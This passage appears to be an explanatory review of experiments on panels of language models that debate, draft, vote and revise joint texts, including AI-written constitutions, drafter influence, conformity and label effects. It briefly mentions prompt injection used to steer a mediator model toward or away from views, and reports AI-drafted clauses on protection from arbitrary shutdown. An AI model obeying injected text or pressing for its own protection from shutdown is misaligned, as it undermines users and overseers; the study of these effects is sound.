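3. Each debater read the summary and made a final argument.
4. The secretary wrote the constitution from its summary and the final arguments, without receiving the original proposals.
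5. The debaters voted for or against each point, and the secretary tallied the votes.

The six model families were DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI, GLM-4.5-Air from Z-AI, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2, and Elephant Alpha, whose developer is undisclosed. Each session used a single family for every role. The 40 sessions took place in April 2026 and produced 627 clauses.

**The persona at the top of the list.** To find out whose proposals reached the text, Ricaud and Galushko compared each clause's embedding with the embeddings of passages from the first phase. A clause counted as traceable if it resembled a proposal from its own session more closely than clauses usually resemble proposals from other families' sessions. About half of the clauses were traceable. Of those, the digital-rights expert supplied 36%, the other four debaters about 15% each, and the Hegemon 7%.

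The software loaded the personas alphabetically by file name, so the digital-rights expert came first in all 40 sessions. Ricaud and Galushko attribute its high share to this position. That would resemble the first-speaker bias in debates, but the mechanism would have to be different, because the debaters wrote their proposals independently and the first couldn't have influenced the others. Its position could only have helped later, for instance if the secretary gave more weight to the top of the list.

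The expert also had the advantage of four documents on digital rights, which are useful material for a bill of rights. The Hegemon could consult documents too, but its 7% corresponds to roughly 14% in the sessions it joined, about the same as an ordinary debater. Documents alone therefore don't guarantee influence, though the Hegemon's were about authoritarian constitutions, which the secretary had less reason to use. The expert's proposals may also have resembled the final clauses because both used the standard language of rights. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the order never changed. Shuffling the files before each session would have been an easy way to separate them.

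The Hegemon, the adversary in the debates, voted against 25.4% of the points overall and 93.9% in the sessions run with Z-AI's model. Yet statistical tests found no significant difference in the mix of themes between constitutions written with and without the Hegemon. The protocol partly explains this. Ricaud and Galushko analysed the text from phase four, which the secretary had finished before anyone voted, so a vote against a clause could not change its wording. One opponent among six voters could not defeat a clause either.

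The Hegemon could still have influenced the text through its proposals and arguments. With Mistral and Elephant Alpha, it made little attempt to. Its first proposals were already as cooperative as everyone else's, and it voted for every point. With the other families, it may have changed the wording of some clauses without changing the mix of themes. But the finished constitution from Z-AI's sessions doesn't show that one participant opposed almost all of it.

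Other debaters were much less critical. The libertarian voted against 14.9% of the points, and the communitarian and the pragmatist against 1.9% each. These rates could mean that the secretary found widely acceptable wording, or that the models approve most things. The voters never chose between rival texts, so we can't tell from their votes which explanation is right.

The secretary reported some votes incorrectly. Ricaud and Galushko give no error rate, but they could recover votes from the saved transcripts when a report had failed. An organiser can avoid the problem by having each model return its vote in a fixed format and counting the votes with ordinary software.

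To see what the debate changed, Ricaud and Galushko gave the material from all 40 sessions to two outside models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in July 2026. Each model wrote one constitution from the original proposals alone and another from the debate material that the original secretary had used.

| Theme | Share of clauses without the debate | Share with the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | 4.2% | 6.9% |
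| Existential integrity (such as protection from arbitrary shutdown) | 11.2% | 13.2% |
| Shared resources | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Transparency | 14.3% | 11.5% |
| Freedom of thought and expression | 20.5% | 18.4% |
| Governance | 7.9% | 5.9% |

These shifts are small but larger than chance would explain. The debaters' arguments may not account for all of them, because the debate material also included the original secretary's summary.

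The choice of model family mattered much more. Z-AI's model devoted 50% of its clauses to freedom of thought and expression, while GPT-OSS devoted only 12%. DeepSeek and Gemini devoted about 20% to prohibitions and harm, compared with about 8% for Mistral and Z-AI. Sorting clauses into themes is imprecise, and two human coders agreed on only 64% of a sample. This is a reason to ignore small differences, but it can hardly explain the 38-point gap between Z-AI and GPT-OSS. However, Z-AI's figure comes from only four sessions.

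**Human access.** The brief stated that humans could access the virtual world in half of the sessions and that they couldn't in the rest. Provisions about humans appeared in nine of the 20 sessions with human access and four of the 20 without it. If access made no difference, a gap at least this large would still arise about 18% of the time, so the evidence for an effect is weak. Model family again seems to have mattered more, since Gemini and Mistral wrote 27 of the 33 clauses that mention humans. The brief didn't ask for such clauses in either condition, so an organiser who wants the text to cover a subject should ask for it explicitly.

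In this experiment, the secretary always came from the same family as the debaters, so Z-AI's emphasis on free thought could have come from the proposals, the arguments, the draft or all of them. The outside redrafts come closer to testing different models as drafters, because two developers' models worked from the same material. But Ricaud and Galushko used the second model to check that their result didn't depend on one drafter, and they don't report how the two models' constitutions differed.

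### What a draft contributes

When an endorser revises a draft and produces a good text, the draft may have helped, or the endorser may have been able to write that text anyway. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, separated these possibilities with four measurements:

- $x_1$ is the drafter's accuracy.
- $x_2$ is the reviewer's accuracy when it revises the real draft.
- $x_3$ is the reviewer's accuracy when it answers alone.
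- $x_4$ is the reviewer's accuracy when it revises an empty draft, which has the right format but no relevant content.

The total gain from revision then splits into three parts:

$$x_2 - x_1 = \underbrace{(x_3 - x_1)}_{\text{reviewer's own ability}} + \underbrace{(x_4 - x_3)}_{\text{revision format}} + \underbrace{(x_2 - x_4)}_{\text{content of the draft}}.$$

The experiment used two pairs of models and swapped the roles within each pair. The table shows the results on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,054 programming problems.

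| Task | Drafter | Reviewer | Draft alone | Reviewer alone | With empty draft | With real draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5-mini | 61.6% | 76.3% | 74.7% | 79.3% |
| Science | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.3% | 62.6% | 57.6% | 72.2% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | 33.3% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 87.4% |
| Science | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | 89.9% | 34.3% | 30.8% | 57.6% |
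| Programming | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5-mini | 50.6% | 61.1% | 87.0% | 83.9% |
| Programming | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59.5% | 52.2% | 61.4% | 64.6% |
| Programming | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | 28.5% | 43.1% | 86.0% | 78.1% |
| Programming | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | 43.7% | 28.2% | 26.5% | 51.6% |

On the science questions, Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of GPT-4o-mini's drafts scored 54 points higher than the drafts themselves. Gemini scored slightly higher still when it answered without a draft, so the improvement came from its own ability rather than from the exchange. Comparing only the drafts and revisions would not have shown this.

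Good drafts helped weaker reviewers. GPT-4o-mini scored 57.6% with drafts from Gemini 3 Flash and 34.3% alone. The gain looks a little larger when measured against an empty draft, because the empty multiple-choice draft still contained an arbitrary answer letter that could mislead the reviewer. Keeping Gemini's drafts unchanged would have worked far better, since they were right 89.9% of the time and GPT-4o-mini replaced many correct answers with wrong ones.

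Accuracy therefore depended heavily on which model wrote last. In both pairs and on all three benchmarks, the final answers were more accurate when the stronger model revised the weaker one's draft than when the weaker model revised the stronger one's. The debates run by Xu and colleagues slightly favoured the opposite order, but the majority decided the answer in those debates, whereas the reviewer decided it here.

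The programming results are more relevant to a long joint text. An empty draft raised accuracy sharply for both strong reviewers, and replacing it with a weak model's real draft lowered accuracy by 3.1 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5-mini, the loss grew from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 points on hard ones. Ning and colleagues suggest that the reviewers edited within the draft's structure instead of looking for a better one. A policy text is also open-ended, so endorsers might improve P's sentences on free buses while keeping P's assumption that the money should go to fares. This is plausible, but nobody can infer from programming problems how large the effect would be.

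The same controls work for the bus panel, which has no answer key. Suppose R recommends free buses for everyone in 70% of runs after reading P's draft, in 20% after an empty draft and in 15% when it writes alone. The content of P's draft then accounts for 50 percentage points of the increase, and the revision format for 5. If R instead recommended free buses in 65% of runs when writing alone, its approval of P's draft would mostly reflect what it already recommends without the draft.

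### Choosing one answer or merging several

A panel can also do without a new joint text and adopt one of the independent answers. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, compared the two approaches on 42 open tasks, including computer code, fiction, summaries and policy questions such as the use of facial recognition. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote an answer. The panel then reached its result in one of three ways:

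| How the panel reached its result | Win rate with the original judges | Win rate with two independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Three outside models chose the best answer | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| The three participants voted for the best answer | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Claude Sonnet merged all the answers | 0.179 | 0.312 |

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges preferred the panel's result to a single answer from Claude Opus. Ties count as half, and the rate is corrected for differences between judges. A rate of 0.5 means the panel did as well as Opus alone.

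The original judges had also chosen the winning answers, so they were partly judging their own decisions. With the independent judges, the gap between choosing and merging fell from 0.631 to 0.299, which is still large. The order of the methods stayed the same. A third independent judge rated almost every comparison a tie, and Maryanskyy and colleagues left it out of the main estimate. All the judges were models and may have shared a bias against the style of merged texts.

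Maryanskyy and colleagues explain the result with a simple formula. Let $M$ be the average quality of the answers, $O$ the expected quality of the best one, and $s$ the skill of the selector, from 0 for a random choice to 1 for a perfect one. The expected quality of the chosen answer is

$$Q = sO + (1-s)M.$$

If the panel's answers score 60 on average, its best answer scores 80 and a single strong model scores 70, the panel beats the single model only when the selector has $s > 0.5$. Three copies of Claude Opus had a win rate of only 0.512, as one would expect when the answers are too similar for selection to matter.

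The formula assumes that merging has a selection skill of about 0 and so yields only average quality. In principle, though, a good merger could combine the strengths of the answers it draws on and beat all of them. The experiment had only one merging model, which wrote in a single pass, so the results are good evidence against that procedure but weaker evidence against merging in general.

Choosing one answer to the bus question, instead of merging the answers, moves the influence from the drafter to the selector. If the selector picks P's answer, P's view becomes the conclusion, with no concession to Q or R. But readers can easily identify who wrote the text, whereas in a merged text they have to work out which participant supplied which part and what the drafter left out.

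### Two systems in which one model drafts and the others respond

*Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Committee" in which one model acts as coordinator. It collects the other models' answers and drafts a motion based on them and its own evaluation. The others can prefer the motion, reject it or abstain. This repeats until support reaches 50%, for at most five rounds. If no motion succeeds, the most common answer wins.

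They tested the system on questions that invite stereotypes without giving enough information to answer them. One asks whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. Their bias score simplifies to

$$\frac{\text{stereotyped answers} - \text{answers that reverse the stereotype}}{\text{all answers}}.$$

With seven models, the Committee averaged 0.095 across eight kinds of bias, compared with about 0.18 for a plain vote and 0.08 for a debate among all the models. The system worked well on this task, but the best answer was always the neutral one, so the test can't show whether a coordinator would treat competing views fairly when they are all defensible.

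The rule for failed motions limits the coordinator's power. An endorser that holds the most common answer can reject a motion without fear of ending up with no text. Repeated votes work in the coordinator's favour, because models' answers vary from run to run. If an unchanged motion has a 40% chance of passing each time, independently of earlier attempts, its chance of passing at least once in five rounds is

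$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%.$$

An organiser can prevent this by allowing another vote only after the drafter has made a substantial change.

Du and colleagues assigned models to the Committee's roles at random but don't report results by coordinator. They also tested a chain in which each model read the earlier answers and the last model gave the final answer. Reversing the order to put the less biased models at the end lowered the bias score in seven of nine comparisons, which is some evidence that the last writer matters. With seven models, the score for disability fell from 0.41 to 0.28. Reversing the chain also changed what every model read, so the lower scores can't be attributed to the final writer alone.

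The dissertation *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes agents built to represent members of the Swiss parliament, using their votes, speeches and other documents from 2003 to 2023. A mediator combines the positions of agents from the same party into a "bridging statement", the agents criticise it, and the mediator revises it over several rounds.

On twelve legislative projects, the resulting statements frequently covered more of the views within a party than its official communications did, mainly for left and centre-leaning parties. This is encouraging, but the comparison may not be very demanding, since parties often write press releases to appear united. Criticism gives endorsers more influence than a vote would only if the mediator acts on it. The organiser can check this by listing the changes each agent requested and comparing them with the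 next draft.

A mediator that reads everything is also an obvious target for manipulation. In another part of the dissertation, Gudiño-Rosero studies prompt injection, in which a participant's text contains wording meant to steer the model that processes it. This can amplify one view or suppress another in the consensus statement. Deliberate injection is unlikely in an ordinary panel of three commercial models, but it becomes a real risk if outsiders can submit answers or documents.

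### Does the drafter's identity matter?

There are good reasons to think that the choice of drafter affects the text, although most of the evidence is indirect. The AI constitutions show that model families emphasise different things when given the same task. A drafter has to decide what to include, what to put first and what to shorten, and its own priorities could easily influence those decisions even if it is trying to be neutral. Telling it to act as a secretary may not prevent this, because the instruction doesn't change its training.

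A drafter may also find its own answer more convincing than the others. Earlier studies cited by Maryanskyy and colleagues found that models tend to agree with their own previous output and to favour text they wrote themselves. A participant that merges three answers may therefore keep more of its own, and an endorser may be more willing to approve a draft by a copy of itself. This tendency could explain the poor result of the participants' vote in *When Agents Disagree*. If all three participants voted for their own answers, the vote would have been a tie, and the software broke ties at random. But Maryanskyy and colleagues don't report the individual votes, so the poor result may have had another cause.

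Other findings suggest that a drafter's influence can be limited. When Claude Sonnet was one of the judges of texts it had merged, it still preferred Claude Opus's answers in most cases. This isn't a clean test of self-preference, because both models come from Anthropic. The writer in the analyst-and-writer experiment also seemed to add little of its own, but the judge only checked the text against a list of desirable points, so it could have missed a change in emphasis or an unlisted addition.

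Ning and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They swapped the roles of models from different developers and found large differences in accuracy. But their questions had correct answers, and their reviewer could replace the draft entirely. None of the experiments described here keeps the answers and endorsers fixed while models from different developers take turns writing a joint text on a contested question. The size of the drafter's influence in a panel like P, Q and R is therefore uncertain, and an organiser would have to measure it.

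### Limiting the drafter's influence

Rotating the drafter is useful both for measurement and as a safeguard. With three models, each writes a draft and the other two vote on it, so one pass takes nine calls. If all the drafts recommend similar spending, the organiser can choose one with some confidence. If P's draft favours fares and Q's favours frequent service, and both gain approval, the panel has approved two incompatible policies. The organiser should then report both, because picking one would hide the disagreement.

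A model that took no part in the debate can also write the draft. It has no earlier answer to defend, but it still has its own priorities and may share a developer with one of the participants, so it should rotate with the other drafters.

**Comparing rival drafts** requires the endorsers to choose between drafts, not just accept one. If all three models vote for their favourite, each may choose its own and produce a tie. Pairwise comparisons usually avoid this, because when two models each support their own draft, the third decides. In the spending example, Q prefers R's 6 million to P's 10 million, and P prefers R's 6 million to Q's 3 million, so R's draft wins regardless of which model wrote first.

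The three comparisons take nine calls, or 18 if each model sees every pair in both orders to cancel the effect of position. The organiser should remove the drafters' names, although a model might still recognise its own style. Pairwise comparisons need drafts that differ in substance, so each drafter should write before seeing the others' drafts.

**Allowing amendments** brings back proposals that the drafter left out. This works best if the endorsers vote on each amendment, because a drafter that can refuse every change keeps most of its power. Models may ask for conflicting changes, as happened in the debates of Cooper and Velásquez.

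Amendments can go round in circles when the options don't fit on a single line. Suppose the models rank three policies as follows:

| Model | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Free for all | Free for low-income residents | More frequent buses |
| Q | More frequent buses | Free for all | Free for low-income residents |
| R | Free for low-income residents | More frequent buses | Free for all |

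A majority of the models prefers free buses for all to free travel for low-income residents, free travel for low-income residents to more frequent buses, and more frequent buses to free buses for all. Whatever the draft recommends, two models would prefer to replace it with another option. The conclusion depends on when the amendments stop, so the organiser should fix the number of rounds in advance and check whether a different order of amendments would change the result.

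**Attaching dissents** leaves the text as it is but shows the reader who disagreed and why. Each model that voted against the text, or would have preferred another, writes a short statement, and the organiser prints it unedited below the conclusion. This takes one call per dissenting model. The drafter shouldn't summarise the dissents, since that would give it control over the objections to its own work.

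A model may invent an objection if the organiser insists on one, so it should be free to answer that it has none. The organiser can check that reply against the model's independent answer. If Q originally wanted more frequent buses but then approved P's text without dissent, the organiser can ask Q what changed its view and print Q's first answer beside the conclusion.

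## Why models adopt another model's answer

Suppose model Q first recommends more frequent buses, then switches to free buses after reading model P's case for them. The organiser can ask Q why it switched, but the reasons it gives may have little to do with the change. Four causes could each produce this switch. P may have given a better argument, or a third model, R, may have sided with P and left Q outnumbered. Q may have given P's message extra weight because of a name or description attached to the message. Or Q may tend to agree with whatever another participant proposes.

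To separate these causes, the organiser has to change one and hold the others fixed:

| Cause | What the organiser changes | What would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Better argument | The quality of P's reasons, for example by adding a false ridership figure | Q switches less often after the flawed version |
| Number in agreement | How many participants give P's answer, without new reasons | Q switches more often as the number grows |
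| Stated speaker | The name or description attached to the same message | Q switches more often under one description |
| Habit of agreeing | Which side one unnamed participant takes, with equally weak reasons each time | Q moves towards either side |

Each test also needs the usual runs in which Q reconsiders alone. The causes are easy to confuse in an ordinary transcript. For instance, Q both faces a majority and reads two sets of reasons when P and R agree.

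### Debate compared with the same effort alone

Batra and colleagues ran several of these tests on three small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. Their 2,400 questions cover knowledge, moral and policy judgements, and requests that a model might refuse. Of these, 700 have no reference answer. One example is "Should legislators face strict term limits?", which resembles the bus question.

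Each panel consisted of three copies of one model. In a debate round, each copy read the question, its own last response and the other two copies' responses. The control condition, called reflection, used the same message and number of rounds but left out the other copies' responses. Any difference between the two conditions therefore comes from reading those responses and not from extra computation.

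Contact between copies of a model greatly increased agreement. After twelve rounds, 94–99% of the groups that had disagreed at the start were unanimous, compared with about 36% of the groups whose members reflected alone. With Qwen, contact raised unanimity by 37 points on moral trade-offs and 34 points on public policy. It made almost no difference on clear moral norms, where the copies already agreed. Accuracy after three rounds was at most about one point higher than with a simple vote on the first answers.

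To describe how much independence remains, the researchers calculate an effective number of voters. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the copies' successes and failures on the same questions, three copies count as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

independent ones. On questions with a reference answer where the copies first disagreed, debating groups were worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds, and reflecting groups 1.70 to 2.10.

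When a group of three copies of a model began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous within three rounds, it settled on the majority's answer 73–83% of the time, depending on the model. This is limited evidence that the copies followed the majority, because a group that adopted the opening answer of one randomly chosen member would end up with the majority's answer 67% of the time. The majority may also have had better arguments.

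### Answers that come before the reasons

Batra and colleagues also tested whether a copy reaches its new answer through the reasoning it writes. They took responses in which a copy had changed its answer, went back to the point after it had read the others but before it had written anything, and forced it to choose an option.

| | Forced choice matched the new answer, debate | Same, reflection |
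|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

About half to two-thirds of the changes in debate were already detectable before the copy had written any of its own reasoning. With Qwen, inserting neutral filler before the forced choice left the gap between debate and reflection intact. Inserting reasoning that Qwen had written for an unrelated question reduced the gap from 43 points to 4.6, mainly by raising the match rate in reflection to 48%. The experiment doesn't explain this increase.

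If Q writes that P's ridership figures persuaded it, the organiser should treat this as a guess about why Q changed its answer. But an early answer doesn't show that Q ignored the figures. A model processes an argument while reading it, so a good argument could change its answer just as early as a majority or an impressive title.

### The answer and the reasoning in a message

To see which part of a message moves the reader, Batra and colleagues measured the balance between the reader's old answer $X$ and the other copy's answer $Y$:

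$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X).$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives each option. The experiment compared messages containing only the other copies' final answers, only their reasoning, both, or neither. With Qwen, answers alone raised $m$ by 0.59, which multiplies the odds of $Y$ against $X$ by 1.8. Reasoning alone raised it by 1.31, a factor of 3.7, and both together raised it by 1.95, a factor of 7. Reasoning accounted for 69% of the sum of the two separate effects. On moral and policy questions, its share was between 66% and 70% for all three models.

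This suggests that the models do more than count answers, but 69% probably overstates how much the arguments contributed, because a reader can often infer the final answer even after the researchers removed the line stating it. The split also doesn't show that better reasoning has more influence than worse reasoning. Testing that would require comparing a sound and a flawed argument for the same answer.

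The two effects also combine differently in different models. For Llama, their sum was 0.69 below the effect of the full message, and for Gemma it was 0.43 above. Showing participants only each other's verdicts will therefore weaken their influence on one another, but by an amount that depends on the model.

### Credentials, track record and ownership

In another test, Batra and colleagues described the author of a message as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The descriptions were invented. To compare the two cues, the researchers copied the model's internal state just before its answer from a prompt with one description into a prompt with the other. The table gives the results as factors by which the odds of adopting the answer change:

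| Change in the stated source | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor instead of member of the public, record unknown | 1.08 | 1.01 | 2.21 |
| Strong instead of poor record, member of the public | 1.75 | 2.40 | 6.72 |
| Professor with a poor record instead of no description | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

A source's track record influenced every model more than the source's status did. This remained true after the researchers scaled the two internal changes to the same size, although for Gemma the effect of track record was then only 1.4 times as large. When a source had a poor record, being a professor made no clear difference for Qwen and slightly reduced the message's influence on the other two models.

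Giving more weight to a good record is sensible if the record is real. But these models' only evidence of P's record was a phrase in brackets, so an organiser could shift the conclusion by introducing P as "usually right about transport", without adding any facts about buses.

The same researchers also swapped the labels on two responses, so that a model saw another copy's response as its own previous opinion and its own response as the other copy's. Labelling a response as the model's own multiplied the odds that the model would give the answer in it by 2.1 for Qwen, 3.0 for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma. Placing the model's own response before the others rather than after them changed the odds by at most about 3%.

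These experiments used copies of models with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, debating in English in one format. The methods apply to larger models, at least where the organiser can see their probabilities, but the figures may not hold for those models.

### Hiding who said what

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed the labels that identified a model's own answer. Five copies of a model answered a question, and each then read its own answer and one other copy's. The standard prompt identified which answer was the copy's own, while the anonymised prompt presented both as opinions from agents, in random order.

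They recorded how often a copy adopted the other answer and how often it kept its own, counting only cases where the two differed. The results on 272 professional medicine questions were:

| Model | Adopted, labelled | Kept, labelled | Adopted, anonymised | Kept, anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.0% | 19.2% | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.9% | 27.4% | 49.8% | 47.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.8% | 38.2% | 50.9% | 47.3% |
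| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 54.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.4% | 48.6% | 40.8% | 47.5% |

When two answers disagreed, Qwen2.5 32B gave up its own four out of five times if labels showed which answer was its own and which came from another copy of the model, but chose almost evenly without the labels. Across five models and four sets of questions, labels made models more likely to choose the other copy's answer in 18 of 20 combinations.

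Choi and colleagues describe the gap between adopting and keeping as

$$\Delta = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{other}} - \alpha_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{other}} - w_{\text{own}})}{A}.$$

Each $\alpha$ is the strength of the copy's earlier belief in an answer, each $w$ is the weight the copy gives to a text because of its label, and $A$ is the total strength of the copy's beliefs after reading. Hiding the labels should make the two weights equal, so the drop in $\Delta$ measures the labels' influence. For Qwen2.5 32B on medicine, the drop was $0.608 - 0.024 = 0.584$.

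If two identical copies of a model wrote the answers and nothing marks whose is whose, neither copy can favour its own. Each should pick its own answer about half the time, whether it judges arguments well or picks at random. The even split without labels therefore confirms that the labels caused the gap, but doesn't show that the copies started judging answers on their merits.

There is some separate evidence that the models judged answers better with the labels hidden. With Qwen2.5 32B on medicine, hiding the labels cut the rate at which copies switched from a correct answer to a wrong one by 64.3%, and the rate at which they switched from a wrong answer to a correct one by only 14.9%. But the accuracy of the group's vote stayed largely the same in the three models tested.

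The wording of the prompt may have contributed to the label effect. In the standard prompt, the copy's own opinion comes first, then the other copy's, then an instruction to consider "these agents' opinions". That phrase seems to refer only to the other copy's opinion, whereas in the anonymised prompt it covers both. The organiser could test this by keeping the labels and instructing the copy to consider both opinions equally.

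The two label experiments had opposite results. In the study by Choi and colleagues, models that knew which answer was their own tended to favour the other one. In the label swap by Batra and colleagues, models favoured whichever text the prompt presented as theirs. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. Batra and colleagues measured the answer before the model had written any reasons, while Choi and colleagues measured it afterwards. A model might favour its own text at first and move away from it while writing its reasons, though neither study tests this.

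For the bus panel, hiding the participants' names and whose answer is whose removes one possible reason for a model to change its answer. It also hides which participant has the better record, but there may be no relevant record for a question about priorities.

### Voting for another model's rule

The experiments on labels used copies of one model, but *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) also tested groups of different models. The models wrote laws for four invented disputes about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every model proposed a rule, gave reasons and voted for one proposal, possibly its own. A winning rule earned its author ten points, and a tie earned five.

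Ten open models, including DeepSeek-R1, Llama 2 and Gemma 3, played in mixed groups of ten different models and in groups of five copies of the same model. In mixed groups, most models voted for their own rule in 15–33% of rounds, and Llama 3 had the highest rate, at 44%. In groups of copies, the rate reached 87% for Llama 2 and 74% for Qwen 3. Voting for another model's rule can lose the voter points, so models in mixed groups voted for each other's rules more often than would be expected if they were simply trying to score points.

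Some of the comparisons are misleading because the groups differ in size. Participants voting at random would choose themselves 20% of the time in a group of five and 10% in a group of ten, which is too small a difference to explain self-voting rates of 87% and 74%. But group size may explain why the first proposer's rule prevailed more often in the same-model runs (25%) than in the mixed ones (12%). If all proposals had equal chances, these figures would be 20% and 10%. Hota and Jokinen treat the same-model results as descriptive only, because groups of identical copies lack the variation between participants that they consider necessary for statistical tests.

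In the mixed groups, some models won far more often than others. Of 120 rounds, 90 had a winner, so each model would have won nine if support were equal. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 and Llama 2 won 16, while Llama 3 and Gemma 3 won one each. Chance is very unlikely to explain such an uneven result.

DeepSeek-R1 may have written better rules or argued for them better. But the voters could also see who had won earlier rounds and how many points each model had, so its success may have attracted further votes. Hota and Jokinen also didn't check whether the proposals differed in substance. If several were much the same, a vote for one over another could reflect wording or reputation. Hiding the proposers' names and scores and shuffling the proposals would show how much of DeepSeek-R1's lead came from the rules.

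### Repeated averaging and the pull of numbers

A few simple models of opinion change show what number and stubbornness can do even without any arguments. Morris DeGroot's version assumes that each participant repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of everyone's:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t).$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is participant $i$'s opinion after round $t$, such as the probability it gives to free buses for everyone. The weight $w_{ij}$ is how much $j$'s opinion influences $i$'s, where $j$ can be $i$ itself. The weights are never negative, and each participant's weights add up to 1.

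Suppose P starts at 0.9 and never moves, while Q and R start at 0.3 and average equally over all three. After one round, Q and R are at $(0.3 + 0.3 + 0.9)/3 = 0.5$. In general, they are at

$$x(t) = 0.9 - 0.6\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^t.$$

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Q and R | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

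Both end at 0.9, although two of the three participants began well below one half. P's position prevails only because P doesn't change it. A panel that stopped after two rounds would already favor free buses.

The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which Bause and colleagues fitted to debates, adds a pull back toward each participant's opening opinion. If the strength of this pull, called stubbornness, is 0, the model reduces to DeGroot's rule, and if it is 1, the participant never moves. If Q and R both have stubbornness $s$, they settle at $0.9/(1+2s)$, which is 0.45 when $s = 0.5$. They stay below one half only if $s$ is above 0.4, so even fairly stubborn participants can adopt the answer of one that never moves.

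These rules treat every opinion as a number to average, so agreement never makes anyone more confident than the most confident participant. An earlier theory of model debate by Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, has agreement accumulate instead. A model infers an underlying idea $\theta$ from the texts it reads, and each other answer $z_j$ multiplies the weight of the ideas that would make that answer likely:

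$$P(z \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_n) \propto \sum_\theta P(z\mid\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(z_j\mid\theta).$$

If each of two answers is twice as likely under one idea as under its rival, together they multiply the odds of the first idea by four, and five such answers multiply them by 32. This calculation treats every answer as separate evidence, even when copies of one model wrote them all. Estornell and Liu prove that, as the number of similar answers grows, the idea they share outweighs the other responses and the question itself. Their theorem concerns very large groups, however, so it doesn't show how strong this effect is among three participants.

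### Groups that leave their opening range

DeGroot's rule and Friedkin and Johnsen's both update opinions by averaging earlier ones, so a panel that starts between 0.3 and 0.9 must stay in that range. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that panels of language models can move outside their starting range. In one run, three copies of Llama 3.1 70B started with nearly the same view of a patient's symptoms, and the probability they gave to COVID then rose from 0.60 to 0.93.

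To explain this, they add a hidden anchor, an opinion that keeps attracting a participant even though it may never have stated it:

$$x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) - \alpha\sum_{j}A_{ij}\big(x_i(k)-x_j(k)\big) - \beta_i\big(x_i(k)-b_i\big).$$

Here $k$ is the round, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if participant $i$ sees $j$'s answer and 0 otherwise. The strength of the pull towards others is $\alpha$, $b_i$ is participant $i$'s anchor, and $\beta_i$ is the strength of the anchor's pull. In an invented example, P, Q and R all start at 0.60, with anchors at 0.95 and $\beta = 0.34$. Because they agree, the middle term (the pull towards others) is zero, and each participant's next opinion is $0.60 + 0.34 \times 0.35 = 0.72$. Another round takes them to 0.80.

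Pokharel and Dantu tested the idea on ten diagnosis cases, with three runs each. They arranged three copies of a model in a ring, and in each of five rounds, each copy received only the answer of the copy before it.

| Model | Runs that rose more than 0.10 above the opening range | Fit to unseen runs, hidden anchor | Fit, Friedkin and Johnsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 0.44 | 0.04 |
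| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | −0.94 | 0.12 |

A perfect fit would score 1, and a negative value means the fit is worse than always predicting the average change. The hidden anchor clearly helped only for Llama. When a rise of just 0.02 counted as leaving the range, all three models left it in about 75% of runs, but chance could produce that. If all 18 probabilities in a run were random draws, the highest would come after the opening round 83% of the time (15/18).

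The researchers inferred the anchors from the stated probabilities and acknowledge that these anchors may not correspond to anything inside the model. Llama ended on the correct diagnosis in 43% of runs and the other two models in 57%, so the movement wasn't a sign of better judgement.

The multiplication rule offers another explanation. If P, Q and R each give free buses a probability of 0.60, their odds are 3 to 2. If P then reads two supporting answers and doubles its odds for each, its odds rise to 12 to 2, a probability of 0.86, without a hidden anchor. Having a copy reconsider alone would help to separate the explanations. If its probability still rises from 0.60 to 0.93, reconsidering alone is enough to produce the rise, but if it stays at 0.60, the rise depends on reading the other answers.

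### Reasonable learning or failure

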